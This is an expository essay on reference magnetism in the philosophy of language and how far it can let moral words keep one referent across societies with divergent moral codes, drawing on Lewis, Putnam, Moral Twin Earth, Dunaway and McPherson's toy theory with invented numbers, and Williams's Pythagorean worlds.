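# How much divergent moral usage reference magnetism can override

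## What decides which property a moral word refers to?

Reference magnetism is the view in the philosophy of language that some properties are easier to refer to than others because of what those properties are like, regardless of what speakers do. A word can then refer to such a property even when its users often apply it to the wrong things. Moral realists, who believe in objective facts about right and wrong, have used this view to explain how two societies with very different moral codes can both be talking about rightness, and so can contradict each other. How different the codes can become before this explanation fails is much less clear.

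Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or property it is about. It is trivial that "green" refers to the property of being green. Metasemantics is the theory of why it does, even though nothing in the word's shape or sound connects it with that property.

The obvious place to look is how people use the word. They call grass and limes green, but not snow. Philosophers judge the candidate properties by their fit with use, meaning how far an assignment of reference makes the speakers' accepted claims true. This is also called charity, because it credits speakers with true beliefs where possible. If "green" referred to blueness, nearly everything anyone says about the colour of grass would be false, which is a good reason to think that it doesn't.

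Fit with use, though, does not easily rule out odd candidates that agree with greenness wherever anyone has looked. The best-known is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and within speakers' reach, or blue and beyond it. Every emerald that anyone has handled is both green and grue. Even the general belief that all emeralds are green does not rule out grue. Some emeralds presumably lie too deep for anyone to find, and those are green but not grue, so the belief would be false if "green" meant grue and "emerald" kept its usual meaning. But an interpreter can also reinterpret "emerald" to cover emeralds within reach and blue sapphires beyond it. All of these things are grue, so the belief is true again.

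Magnetists explain why "green" doesn't mean grue by saying that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, which gives greenness an advantage of its own. An elite (or "natural" or "joint-carving") property marks an objective division in reality. A property's eligibility is the advantage it has as a candidate for reference because it is elite. A reference magnet is a property so eligible that a word can refer to it even when a rival fits the word's use better. The magnet is a metaphor. Eligibility is supposed to be part of what it is for a word to refer to a property, and it doesn't cause anyone to use the word in one way or another.

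### Lewis's reply to Putnam

Reference magnetism entered the debate through two papers by the American philosopher David Lewis, *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). Lewis credits the idea to G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists in 1980, though he was not a realist himself. Both papers answer an argument by Hilary Putnam. Lewis gives his own version of the argument and warns that he may not have it quite right.

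Suppose that only the speakers' total theory of the world fixes reference, so that their words refer to whatever would make that theory true. Then far too many assignments of reference qualify. Imagine a world with three objects, a cat named Bruce, a teapot and a star, and a speaker who accepts that Bruce is a cat and that the teapot and the star are not. Now reassign the words so that "Bruce" names the teapot, "the teapot" names the star, "the star" names Bruce, and "cat" applies only to the teapot. "Bruce is a cat" is still true, because "Bruce" names the teapot and "cat" applies to it. "The teapot is not a cat" is also still true, because "the teapot" names the star and "cat" doesn't apply to it. The same holds for any one-to-one reshuffling $\pi$ of the objects, applied both to what the names refer to and to the membership of every class. Since $x$ belongs to a class $F$ exactly when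 $\pi(x)$ belongs to $\pi(F)$, every sentence keeps its truth value.

So use, meaning the sentences people accept, does little to settle what words refer to. Worse, almost any consistent theory will come out true in almost any world with enough things in it. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory that is ideal by every empirical test might still be false. Lewis found this incredible and looked for the faulty premise.

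Putnam had a reply to anyone who proposed an extra constraint on reference, such as a causal link between speaker and object. Stating the constraint adds one more sentence to the theory, and a reshuffled interpretation can make that sentence true along with the rest. Lewis answered that a correct interpretation must conform to the constraint, which is different from making the statement of the constraint true. He thought the missing constraint concerned the referents themselves, not speakers or causal channels. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, and only the few that follow real similarities and differences are eligible for reference. In a world of realistic size, a reshuffled interpretation would assign "cat" a jumble of puddles, stars and old shoes, which counts against the interpretation because that class is ineligible.

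Merrill had treated eligibility as all or nothing, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. He ranked the class of silver things as more elite than the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things, with all four far above the countless classes that have no pattern. He counted the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, as the most elite. Other properties are more elite the shorter the chains of definition that link them to the fundamental ones, and the chains for cats and pencils are already long. People still have words for cats and pencils, and until recently had none for the flavours of quarks, because eligibility has to be balanced against making the speakers' theory true. Lewis left the terms of that balance vague.

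A word can still refer to a property with low eligibility. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis discusses "quaddition", an operation Saul Kripke made up, which matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 for large ones. Lewis argues that someone who does ordinary sums intends to add rather than quadd, even if she has never considered a large number, because quadding is less eligible. But if she went out of her way to quadd, she would succeed.

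Scholars dispute whether Lewis himself held the standard version of reference magnetism, on which a predicate means the most elite property that more or less fits its usage. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson calls this reading of Lewis orthodox and contrasts it with Wolfgang Schwarz's claim that it misreads him. Weatherson himself argues that, for Lewis, eligibility affects the meanings of words only by shaping which beliefs we can reasonably attribute to people. The metaethical debate has mostly relied on the standard version, so the historical dispute doesn't undermine that debate, but Lewis's authority supports the standard version less than it seems to.

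### Water and Moral Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, published in 1975, gave moral philosophers their model. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and which people there call "water". Most philosophers who consider the case judge that our word refers to H2O and theirs to XYZ, although both populations are equally disposed to apply the word to clear drinkable liquids. A causal theory of reference explains this well, since H2O has regulated our use of "water" and XYZ has regulated theirs. When a visitor from Earth denies that the local liquid is "water" and a resident insists that it is, both may be speaking truly, because they are talking about different substances.

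Some realists hoped to treat moral words the same way. Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that a term refers to a kind when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. If "good" works like that, goodness can be a natural property that we discover by inquiry, as chemists discovered the composition of water, without having to define it first.

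Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this proposal in three papers of 1991 and 1992, using an imagined planet they called Moral Twin Earth. They meant the attack to support noncognitivism, the position that moral sentences do not state facts as ordinary descriptions do. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* gives a compact version of the case. In it, people on Earth apply "good" to the options that produce the most happiness overall, and resent those who choose options that produce less. People on Moral Twin Earth apply "good" to the options that they could will as a universal law, and resent those who act otherwise. The use of the word therefore follows a different property on each planet. Yet the word has the same practical role on both, where practical role means the part it plays in deliberation, blame and criticism, as distinct from the acts people apply it to. On both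 planets, people use the word to reason about well-being, normally act on their judgements about what is "good", and treat those judgements as especially important in deciding what to do.

An Earthling and a Twin Earthling consider killing one innocent person to save many. The Earthling calls it "good" and the Twin Earthling calls it "not good". Horgan and Timmons say that the two plainly disagree, with the Twin Earthling denying what the Earthling asserts. On a causal theory like Boyd's, as they read it, the two words refer to different properties, so the dispute should disappear as the dispute over "water" did. Because it doesn't, they conclude that the causal theory is wrong about moral words.

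"Water" and "good" differ in semantic stability, the degree to which a word keeps its referent when its use or surroundings change. The referent of "water" changes with the local chemistry, but if the judgement about Moral Twin Earth is correct, "good" keeps its referent even where people call a very different set of acts good.

Much depends on that judgement, which is an intuition about an imaginary case. Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that such intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Philosophers also dispute whether two people must refer to the same property to disagree at all. But most people who hear the story seem to think the inhabitants of the two planets really disagree, and a realist who says they are merely talking past each other will have trouble explaining why it seems otherwise.

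Some realist replies don't involve reference magnets. Väyrynen argues that Horgan and Timmons overlooked Boyd's condition that speakers refer to goodness only if their reasoning, when bias and luck do not interfere, tends over time towards the truth about it. If people on the two planets would converge as they went on reasoning, they were discussing one property all along. If they would never converge, Väyrynen thinks it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good". Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, had earlier suggested that moral words refer to moral kinds, whose boundaries we find by doing moral theory, and that we would be wrong to defer to scientists about them as we do about water. On this view, two communities can mean the same thing by "good" even though they respond to very different natural kinds, so long as those kinds amount to one moral kind.

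### Eligibility as an answer

The reply from eligibility goes back to Mark van Roojen's "Knowing Enough to Disagree" (2006). Several properties fit each planet's use of "good" moderately well, including producing the most happiness and passing the universal-law test. Suppose that one of these properties is far more elite than the others. It might be one of those two or a third that people on neither planet have quite identified. Its eligibility then makes up for whatever it lacks in fit on both Earth and Moral Twin Earth, so both planets' words refer to it. People on at least one planet are misapplying their word, and the two travellers disagree about a single question.

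A difference between Moral Twin Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth supports the reply. In Putnam's case, each planet has only one of the two substances, H2O or XYZ. But as Väyrynen points out, people on both moral planets encounter both moral properties, since many of the acts around them maximise happiness and many pass the universal-law test. The same candidates are therefore available on both planets, and any difference in their eligibility counts equally on each. With "water", it is natural to say that each planet has its own genuine chemical kind, neither much more elite than the other, and that local use determines which one the word refers to.

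Edwards (2013), in *The Eligibility of Ethical Naturalism*, applied Lewis's notion of eligibility to two forms of ethical naturalism, the position that moral properties are natural ones. One is the synthetic form that Boyd defends, and the other is analytical descriptivism, which ties moral words to descriptions drawn from moral thinking as a whole. Edwards argues that neither has a safeguard against a word's referent shifting from one community to the next, and that eligibility can supply one, more convincingly for a modified analytical descriptivism than for a modified form of Boyd's view. In 2016 Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson made the case more general. They looked for a single metasemantic theory to explain why central moral words are semantically stable and many descriptive words are not, and argued that reference magnetism, with some further assumptions, is the most attractive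 one.

All three versions require a suitably elite moral property, and Lewis's ranking doesn't readily show that there is one. If a property's rank depends on how briefly it can be defined in terms of mass and charge, goodness would seem to rank low, and it isn't obvious that it would rank much higher than its rivals. Edwards ends by asking whether eligibility and joint-carving have any place in ethics. A magnetist can say that properties can be elite for reasons other than closeness to physics, but then has to say what those reasons are.

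In a 2025 book, Timothy Williamson defends moral realism and allows that one community's evaluative distinctions may be more joint-carving than another's. Clarke-Doane (2026) objects in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that this wouldn't tell anyone what to do. Even if reference magnetism guarantees that everyone uses "ought" to express the same property, he argues, the question of whether to kill one person to save five is as open as before. That seems right, but it concerns the practical importance of the result and leaves the claim about reference standing.

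The more immediate difficulty is how strong the pull should be. If it is weak, happiness and universal law are different enough that each planet's usage will make its word refer to its own property, and the disagreement that the theory was supposed to explain disappears. So the pull has to outweigh a good deal of what people on at least one planet say, over their whole history and with full conviction. But the Moral Twin Earth case sets no upper limit on its strength. Lewis's sum-doer can mean quaddition if she makes the effort, and presumably a society can likewise use a word in moral-sounding ways and mean something other than goodness by it. If the pull is too strong, this becomes impossible. A society could spend a thousand years praising as "good" whatever the rest of us abhor, and the theory would still count its people as talking about goodness and getting it wrong.

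## How can a word refer to a property its users misapply?

Lewis never said how much eligibility makes up for how much misuse, so his version of the theory can't settle whether people on Moral Twin Earth mean the same thing by "good" as people on Earth. Dunaway and McPherson's 2016 paper on reference magnetism and moral words uses a simplified model, a toy theory, in which the trade-off is explicit. For a single word it works roughly like this:

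1. Take all the properties that the word might refer to.
2. Score each one for fit with use. If speakers have judged a hundred lumps of metal to be "gold" or "not gold", and ninety of those judgements would be true if the word referred to gold, then gold's fit is 0.9.
3. Score each one for eligibility, with more elite properties scoring higher.
4. Add the two scores. The word refers to the property with the highest total.

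*Reality and Morality* (Dunaway 2020) states the general view that reference depends partly on speakers' linguistic dispositions and partly on metaphysical facts about which properties are privileged. Speakers don't have to weigh these factors themselves, and they can refer to an elite property without knowing that it is elite.

Lewis's own proposal was also a toy theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains that he didn't think it was really true, only close enough to the truth for his argument with Putnam. It takes use to consist of the sentences that people are strongly and stably disposed to assert, rather than those they have actually asserted. A farmer who calls a cow a "horse" in thick fog, and takes it back when she gets closer, has no stable disposition to call it a horse. Errors like hers barely reduce the fit between a word's use and its meaning,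 so any theory that gives use a role can allow for them. Errors that speakers would never take back are harder to accommodate.

### Breaking a tie and overriding use

Eligibility could play a small or a large role in fixing reference, and two of Dunaway and McPherson's invented properties, gappycat and goldite, show the difference. In a simple version, a gappycat is any cat outside one remote valley that no speaker will ever visit. Every animal that anyone has called a "cat" is therefore also a gappycat. If speakers have no opinions about the valley, the two properties fit their use of "cat" equally well. But whether an animal is inside the valley makes no difference to what it is like, so being a cat is more elite, and "cat" refers to cats. Here eligibility only has to break a tie, which it could do even if it counted for very little.

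Something is goldite if it is either gold or iron pyrite (fool's gold). Imagine a community whose members can't tell the two apart and call both of them "gold". Goldite fits their use better than gold does, because it includes the pyrite they call "gold". Even so, it seems natural to say that they have a word for gold and have mistaken pyrite for it. If that is correct, eligibility has overridden fit with use and made their word refer to gold rather than goldite.

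Statements of reference magnetism often leave open whether eligibility only breaks ties between interpretations that fit usage equally well or can also outweigh some loss of fit. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, gives Lewis's requirement as the claim that a correct interpretation must, other things being equal, assign reasonably natural properties to predicates, and "other things being equal" could be read either way. Gert (2023), in *Neopragmatism as a solution to Twin Earth problems*, calls the two roles tiebreaking and trumping, and he thinks that Dunaway and McPherson rely on trumping. They have to, because people on Moral Twin Earth consistently apply "good" to the acts that pass the universal-law test. That property therefore fits their usage much better than its rivals, which leaves no tie for eligibility to break.

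The tiebreaking role is easier to defend. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, defines a reference-magnetic property only in terms of ties. Suppose two theories of a language differ only in whether some word refers to *a* or to *b*, and both explain people's use of the word equally well. If the word in fact refers to *a*, and *a* wins all similar ties, then *a* is reference-magnetic. His example is the word "mass" before the twentieth century. What physicists then said fit rest mass, which is the same for every observer, about as well as relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Hartry Field concluded that the old word didn't definitely refer to either. But if Newton was talking about rest mass, which is what physicists now call "mass", then something broke the tie.

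According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest an even weaker claim, that other things being equal, people refer to a more natural property in a larger share of the physically possible worlds. For example, intelligent aliens, if there are any, are much more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for some arbitrary mixture of three-, four- and five-sided figures. A moral realist could accept this and infer that most possible societies with moral words talk about rightness. But that would not settle what a particular society with a strange code talks about, which is the case Horgan and Timmons pressed.

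The goldite example is also weaker evidence for override than it looks. People who use the word "gold" generally defer to assayers, and would stop calling a lump "gold" if they learned that it was a different substance. An opponent can argue that these dispositions are part of use, and that gold therefore fits use better than goldite does, without any help from magnetism. A clearer test would involve people who learn all the chemistry and still call pyrite "gold", without thinking they had made a mistake. But then it is much more tempting to say that their word means goldite. Moral Twin Earth resembles this community if its people would keep their moral judgements after learning every relevant fact about the acts they judge.

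### When rightness wins

To say how large a misfit eligibility can override, the toy theory needs a weight, $w$, for how much fit one unit of eliteness is worth. Let $F(P)$ be the fit of a property $P$ and $E(P)$ its eliteness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The property's eligibility is then $w \times E(P)$. Suppose that the candidates for "right" are rightness, $R$, and a rival, $Q$, that fits the users' judgements better. The word refers to rightness if

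$$F(R) + wE(R) > F(Q) + wE(Q),$$

which is the same as

$$w\,[E(R) - E(Q)] > F(Q) - F(R).$$

Reference magnetism overrides usage when rightness fits that usage less well than the rival property does, but its extra pull over the rival is greater than the loss of fit.

Here is an example with a weight of 0.5. All of the numbers are invented, since nobody has a way of measuring either quantity.

| | Fit | Eliteness | Eligibility | Total |
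|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightness | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.25 |
| Rival | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The pull (0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30) exceeds the loss of fit (0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15), so the word refers to rightness. Its users are therefore wrong in one judgement out of five, whereas they would have been wrong in only one out of twenty if the word had referred to the rival.

As long as the weight and the eliteness scores stay the same, the pull stays at 0.30 however people use the word. The word therefore refers to rightness until the loss reaches 0.30, which happens when the fit of rightness falls to 0.65 and both totals are 1.10. On Lewis's theory, a tie makes the word indeterminate between the two properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that near-ties might do so too. Below 0.65, the word refers to the rival. If the fit fell from 0.66 to 0.64, users would go from being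 wrong about rightness a third of the time to being right about the rival nineteen times out of twenty.

Suppose there were a chain of societies, each of which differed from its neighbour in one judgement out of a hundred. Somewhere along the chain, the word would abruptly change its referent, although no two neighbours would notice much difference in how they use it. A zone of indeterminacy would make the change less abrupt, but a reference magnetist still has to accept that societies on either side of the zone use the word to refer to different properties.

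The result also depends on the other numbers. With the original fits, the rival would win if its eliteness were above 0.60, or if the weight were below 0.25. If the weight were 1, rightness would win with a fit as low as 0.36, so a society could be wrong in nearly two-thirds of its judgements and still be talking about rightness. The toy theory doesn't determine the weight, so it has to be settled by something else, such as what ordinary words evidently mean.

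Two societies refer to the same property only if that property passes the test for each society separately. If the elite property is that of producing the most happiness, it fits usage on Earth best, so its eliteness has to override usage only on Moral Twin Earth. If the elite property is a third one that neither planet's usage quite follows, its eliteness has to override usage on both planets.

### What the result assumes

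The inequality favours rightness only on several assumptions about properties. One, which Williams makes explicit, is that eliteness comes in amounts that we can compare with amounts of fit. If we measure Lewis's chains of definition by counting their logical connectives, degrees of naturalness are whole numbers and it makes sense to add them. Adding them would not make sense if some properties were not comparable in naturalness, or if we had a ranking with no distances between the ranks. We could still say that cats are more natural than gappycats, but there would be no fact about whether the gap between rightness and its rival was worth 0.15 of fit. A ranking alone therefore supports little more than tiebreaking.

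Lewis's measure of naturalness may not provide the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry, which Sider raised in 1995, that many properties we care about have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms. Greenness and grueness would then be equally natural by that measure.

Dunaway takes a different approach, on which eliteness has no definition and we find out which properties have it by seeing which ones appear in basic laws. Charge appears in the laws because it is elite, not the other way around. So a property like rightness could be elite despite its distance from physics. Gert, who is critical of this approach, compares the proposal to explaining why opium makes people sleepy by saying that it has a "dormitive virtue", which only names what we wanted explained. This seems a fair complaint about explanation. It doesn't show that rightness isn't elite,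 but a magnetist still needs an independent reason to believe that it is.

Dunaway and McPherson also assume what they call the necessity of eliteness, that a property is equally elite in every possible situation. Most philosophers who use the notion accept something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* quotes Lewis saying that a property is natural or unnatural "simpliciter, not relative to one or another world", and mentions Ross Cameron as an unusual dissenter. Without the assumption, rightness could be elite in our world but much less elite in another, where people using "right" exactly as Moral Twin Earthlings do would refer to the universal-law property. If Moral Twin Earth is a distant planet in our own universe, it is enough to assume that eliteness doesn't vary from planet to planet or with what the inhabitants care about.

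The uniqueness assumption matters more. It holds that, among the properties that fit moral use moderately well, one is far more elite than the rest. The pull depends entirely on the gap $E(R) - E(Q)$. If the rival in the example had an eliteness of 0.80 instead of 0.30, the pull would shrink from 0.30 to 0.05, and the same loss of 0.15 would outweigh it. Making rightness extremely elite doesn't help if the rival is extremely elite too. *Magnetism and Practical Terms*, a chapter of Dunaway's book, accepts this consequence. According to the chapter, people who misapply "right" still refer to rightness and not to a non-elite property that fits their use better, but some possible users may refer to something else if another morally relevant property is also primitively elite.

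The remaining assumption, similarity of extension, keeps the loss of fit small. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists hold that some duties and prohibitions apply even when breaking them would have better results. But the two sides agree about many acts. Both condemn torturing a stranger for fun and approve of pulling a drowning child out of a pond. They disagree about cases such as killing one person to save several, which rarely arise. So when a society's judgements follow a deontological principle, most of them would still be true if its word referred to a consequentialist property.

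The overlap could be smaller than these examples suggest. On a strict form of consequentialism, an act is right only if no alternative open to the agent would have had better results. Most of what people do on an ordinary Saturday fails that test, because they could have spent the time or money on something more useful, yet most deontologists would permit nearly all of it. If the elite property were this strict one, a deontological society would be wrong about a large share of everyday acts, and the loss of fit might be much more than 0.15. It is also unclear which cases to count and how heavily to weigh each of them, and the figure depends on both. Use includes what people are disposed to say about imaginary cases, and philosophers can invent as many cases of killing one to save five as they like.

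### Why "red" shifts with use and "ought" doesn't

A good theory of reference should give some words stable referents and others not. Gert points out that, among the standard examples, the referent of "water" can vary with the physical environment, the referent of "red" varies with how a community is disposed to apply the word, and the referents of basic normative words such as "ought" don't seem to vary in either way. "Legal chess move" is a normative expression of a kind, but it behaves much more like "red".

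| Expression | If people apply it differently | If their surroundings differ |
|---|---|---|
| "ought" | Same referent, up to the threshold | Same referent |
| "water" | Same referent, up to the threshold | Referent can change |
| "red" | Referent changes | Probably the same referent |
| "legal chess move" | Referent changes with the rules | Same referent |

Suppose another community uses the word "red" almost as we do, but also applies it to some shades that we call "orange". It would be strange to say that they are wrong about where red ends. The toy theory can accommodate this because a colour category with its border slightly further towards orange is about as elite as ours, so the pull is roughly zero and fit with usage determines what their word refers to.

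Gert draws a more radical conclusion from colour words, arguing that usage outweighs eliteness so thoroughly that eliteness has no effect on what they refer to. The magnetist can reply that we should expect no effect when the candidate properties are equally elite. That reply works for small shifts of the border, but it is less convincing if there could be a physically neat property close to redness that leaves out some red-looking things. Gert cites Wolfgang Schwarz's remark that we group things with colour words by how they look to us, "no matter if the grouping is physically gerrymandered". It seems unlikely that physicists could discover such a property and thereby show that many red-looking things were never red. To avoid that result, the magnetist has to give eliteness fairly little weight, or give a lot of weight to the link between "red" and how things look as part of use.

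"Water" tolerates changes in use because H2O is an elite kind. If a community's members also called some other clear liquid "water", and couldn't tell it from H2O, they would be misapplying the word, like people who call pyrite "gold". A change in surroundings, however, can change what the word refers to. On Putnam's Twin Earth, "water" refers to XYZ, which is about as elite as H2O and fits the use of the word there better, since it is the liquid people have bathed in all their lives. This is so even though H2O is necessarily just as elite on Twin Earth as it is here.

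Dunaway and McPherson are mainly interested in what they call the deliberative "ought", which people use when working out what to do. On their assumptions, this "ought", like "water", can keep its reference when use changes, because one candidate is much more elite than the others. Unlike "water", it also keeps its reference when surroundings change, because the same candidates are available everywhere, including on Moral Twin Earth.

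Chess suggests that guiding and criticising conduct isn't enough to explain why "ought" is stable. "Legal move" guides and criticises conduct too, at least at the chessboard. But medieval players moved the queen only one square diagonally, and they weren't mistaken about what was legal, because the rules of their own game settled that. No version of the rules is much more elite than the others, so "legal chess move" refers to whatever the local rules allow.

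A moral sceptic could say that moral codes are like the rules of chess, with none much more elite than the rest. The toy theory would then make "ought" as unstable as "legal chess move". So the theory can't show that there is a privileged moral property, because it makes "ought" stable only on the assumption that there is one. Dunaway and McPherson seem to recognise that some readers won't grant this assumption, and they offer those readers an alternative account that aims to explain only why moral words appear to be stable.

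### Links between words

The one-word calculation leaves out the rest of the language. On Williams's account of Lewis's view, the candidates are entire semantic theories, each of which assigns a referent to every word in the language. A theory's fit is how well it matches people's use of whole sentences. Williams proposes treating its eligibility as the sum of the degrees of naturalness of everything it assigns to individual words.

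People's use of moral words includes the links they accept between those words, as well as the acts they apply them to. Many people accept that there is always a strong reason not to do what is wrong, and that a wrong act would still be wrong even if everybody approved of it. If rightness and wrongness bear on everyone's reasons and the rival properties don't, then the claim about reasons is true when "wrong" refers to wrongness and often false when it refers to a rival property.

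Counting accepted links between words as part of use can greatly reduce the loss of fit. To continue with invented numbers, suppose judgements about particular acts make up 70% of use and these links make up the other 30%. Rightness scores 0.80 on acts, as before, and 0.90 on the links, which gives 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83. The rival scores 0.95 on acts but only 0.60 on the links, which gives 0.665 + 0.18 = 0.845. The loss of fit falls from 0.15 to 0.015, so a pull that was too weak before might now be enough. The practical role of a moral word can therefore help the magnetist, although eliteness must still close the remaining gap.

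Some links favour the rival, however. People on Moral Twin Earth accept the sentence "We usually resent people who do what isn't good". They actually resent people who act in ways that couldn't be a universal law, so the sentence is truer if "good" refers to the universal-law property than if it refers to maximising happiness. Links between moral words and people's actual feelings and motives will generally favour the property that those feelings and motives follow. Links to reasons favour rightness only if rightness has a special connection with reasons, which is part of what the realist and the sceptic disagree about.

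An opponent might also reinterpret several words together, as Putnam's argument reshuffles cats, teapots and stars. If "reason", "duty" and "blameworthy" all shift to local counterparts along with "good", the claims linking them can stay true. On Williams's way of totalling eligibility, such an interpretation loses eligibility for each word that gets a less elite referent. It isn't obvious that every one of these losses should count. If "duty" and "blameworthy" have short definitions in terms of "good", penalizing all three words seems to count the same shortfall three times.

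Measuring fit by the truth of accepted sentences has a stranger consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a case of Williams's that Hawthorne developed. Suppose a distant planet happens to match our beliefs about Earth better than Earth does. Interpreting all our names as referring to things on that planet would make more of our sentences true, with no loss of eligibility. Clearly our names don't refer to things there, so the toy theory can't be the whole truth about reference.

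In Lewis's fuller theory, conventions play much of the role that truth plays in the toy version. A sentence has a certain content partly because speakers have a convention of uttering it only if they believe that content. This rules out the distant planet, because people on Earth have no beliefs about it for their sentences to express. But it also makes it harder for eligibility to override usage. If Moral Twin Earthlings call an act "good" only when they believe that it could be a universal law, then interpreting them as talking about happiness conflicts with the convention that gives the sentence its content. Eligibility still matters at every stage of the fuller theory, including the one that determines what people believe, so a magnetist who follows Lewis this far would probably do best to argue that the Twin Earthlings' beliefs were already about rightness.

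## How strong can the pull be without getting ordinary words wrong?

A larger weight on eligibility can override more misuse, so a realist who wants moral words to keep their referents across very different societies has a reason to prefer a large weight. But reference magnetism is a theory about words in general, and a weight large enough to keep the referent of "right" stable might give "rabbit" or "jade" the wrong referent. Ordinary words therefore limit how large the weight can be. To find that limit, a magnetist first needs a way to score how elite the candidate referents are.

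### Measuring eliteness by the length of a definition

Lewis's measure of naturalness is the only fully worked-out one. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, state it as a principle they call Simplicity, which says that one property is more natural than another if and only if it has a simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties than any the other has. A "definition" here is any expression that gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so speakers needn't know it or be able to understand it. They don't think Lewis's idea requires counting symbols. One could let "or" add more complexity than "and", or score a definition by the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that prints it, so that a long but regular definition would still count as simple.

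The measure correctly ranks gold as clearly more elite than goldite. Gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons, which is fairly easy to state in physical terms. A definition of goldite must include all of that and a definition of iron pyrite, joined by "or".

Ordinary large-scale properties, such as being a rabbit or a chair, are harder cases. Dunaway and McPherson credit John Hawthorne's work of 2006 and 2007 with the objection that Lewis's measure doesn't separate these properties from their close neighbours. Nobody has a definition of rabbits in terms of quarks and electrons, and if there is one, it must be enormous. Another property might differ from being a rabbit only in drawing the line between the first rabbits and their ancestors a thousand generations later. Its definition would be about as long, so the two properties would be about equally elite. The same goes for being a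 chair and a neighbouring property that also covers some bar stools.

For "chair" this is a good result. Philosophers call a word semantically plastic if small shifts in how people use it would shift what it refers to. If English speakers had been a little readier to call bar stools "chairs", the word would have included bar stools, and nobody would have been making a mistake. But a realist who relies on magnetism needs "right" to be much less plastic than "chair", and Lewis's measure gives no obvious reason why it should be. A physical definition of producing the most happiness would have to cover every kind of creature that can be happy, and a physical definition of passing the universal-law test would have to cover every kind that can have a will. Both would be extremely long, and it is hard to see why either should be much longer than the other.

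Turning lengths into scores is also a problem. Suppose a definition of rabbits takes a million symbols, and a definition of a neighbouring property that leaves out the rabbits in one remote valley takes ten more. If those ten symbols are to outweigh a loss of fit of 0.1, each symbol must count for at least 0.01. But then any property whose definition is more than 100 symbols shorter than that of rabbits beats them however badly it fits, because fit can't differ by more than 1. "Rabbit" might refer to warm objects that consist mostly of water and weigh between one and three kilograms. Suppose instead that only proportions matter, so that doubling the length of a definition always has the same effect on eliteness. Crude physical properties then have a much smaller advantage, but ten symbols in a million make almost no difference, so being a rabbit is hardly more elite than its neighbour.

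A tiny difference in eligibility can still break a tie. Williams (2007) uses this point in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* to explain why Lewis's reply to Putnam works as well as it does. We specify a reshuffled interpretation by adding a description of the reshuffling to the ordinary interpretation. If the ordinary definition of "cat" takes $n$ symbols, the only definition we have for the reshuffled class takes at least $n + 1$. But as Williams points out, the reshuffled class may have a shorter definition that we haven't found. So on Lewis's measure, eligibility can plausibly break ties in favour of cats and rabbits, but there is little reason to expect it to override much misuse of those words.

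### Interpretations about numbers

The same paper contains a more worrying result about Lewis's measure. Williams considers the simple version of Lewis's theory, on which the correct interpretation must make true all the platitudes that speakers consider too obvious to question. In 1949 the logician Leon Henkin proved that every consistent theory in standard logic has a model, an interpretation that makes all its sentences true, and his proof shows how to build one.

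Williams illustrates the method with a language that has one ordinary word, "dog", and a theory that consists of two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog":

1. Add a name for an example of each, say "Fido" and "Betsy". The theory now includes "Fido is a dog" and "Betsy is not a dog".
2. Let each name refer to itself, so that the world of the model contains only two words.
3. Let "dog" apply to the names that the theory describes as dogs, in this case only "Fido".

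Both of the original sentences are now true, although no dogs are involved. The method works just as well with other objects in place of the words. For example, if 0 replaces "Fido" and 1 replaces "Betsy", "dog" is a word for the number 0.

Suppose that people's platitudes are consistent and leave open whether the world contains only finitely many things. Then for some number $n$, there is an interpretation on which everything these people say is about the whole numbers below $n$, and all of their platitudes are true. Someone could write this interpretation down as an extremely long but finite list of the numbers that each word applies to. Let $m$ be the number of connectives ("and", "or" and so on) in this list. Since the list involves only arithmetic, $m$ doesn't depend on what the physical world is like.

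The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how many layers of physical structure there are, because its definitions start from the most basic physical properties. Williams imagines a world just like ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, which consist of still smaller ones, for as many layers as we like. Each layer makes the definitions of rabbits and chairs longer, and with enough layers the ordinary interpretation needs more than $m$ connectives. The people in that world do and say just what we do, but by Lewis's measure the interpretation about numbers is more eligible than any sensible one. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean, after the ancient school that held that everything is number.

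Williams lists three costs of accepting that there could be such worlds. The first is that people's names for their friends would refer to friends or to numbers depending on what lies beneath the quarks, even if nothing larger differed. Putnam's Twin Earth is a precedent for reference changing when H2O is replaced by XYZ, but not for this. The second is that our world might be Pythagorean, since $m$ and the length of the ordinary interpretation are both huge, and he sees no reason to think that $m$ is larger. The third is that even if our world isn't Pythagorean, we couldn't tell, so we wouldn't know what our words refer to.

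Giving eliteness less weight doesn't help. The interpretation about numbers fits perfectly, because it makes every platitude true. If the ordinary interpretation fits equally well, the one about numbers wins at any weight above zero because it is shorter. If some of our platitudes are false on the ordinary interpretation, the one about numbers might win even at a weight of zero. Either the measure of eliteness or the measure of fit has to change. Lewis's fuller theory, which includes conventions linking sentences to beliefs, might help, since people who say "There's a dog in the garden" presumably don't have beliefs about the number 0. Williams doesn't argue that the fuller theory fails, but he doesn't think it obviously avoids the problem.

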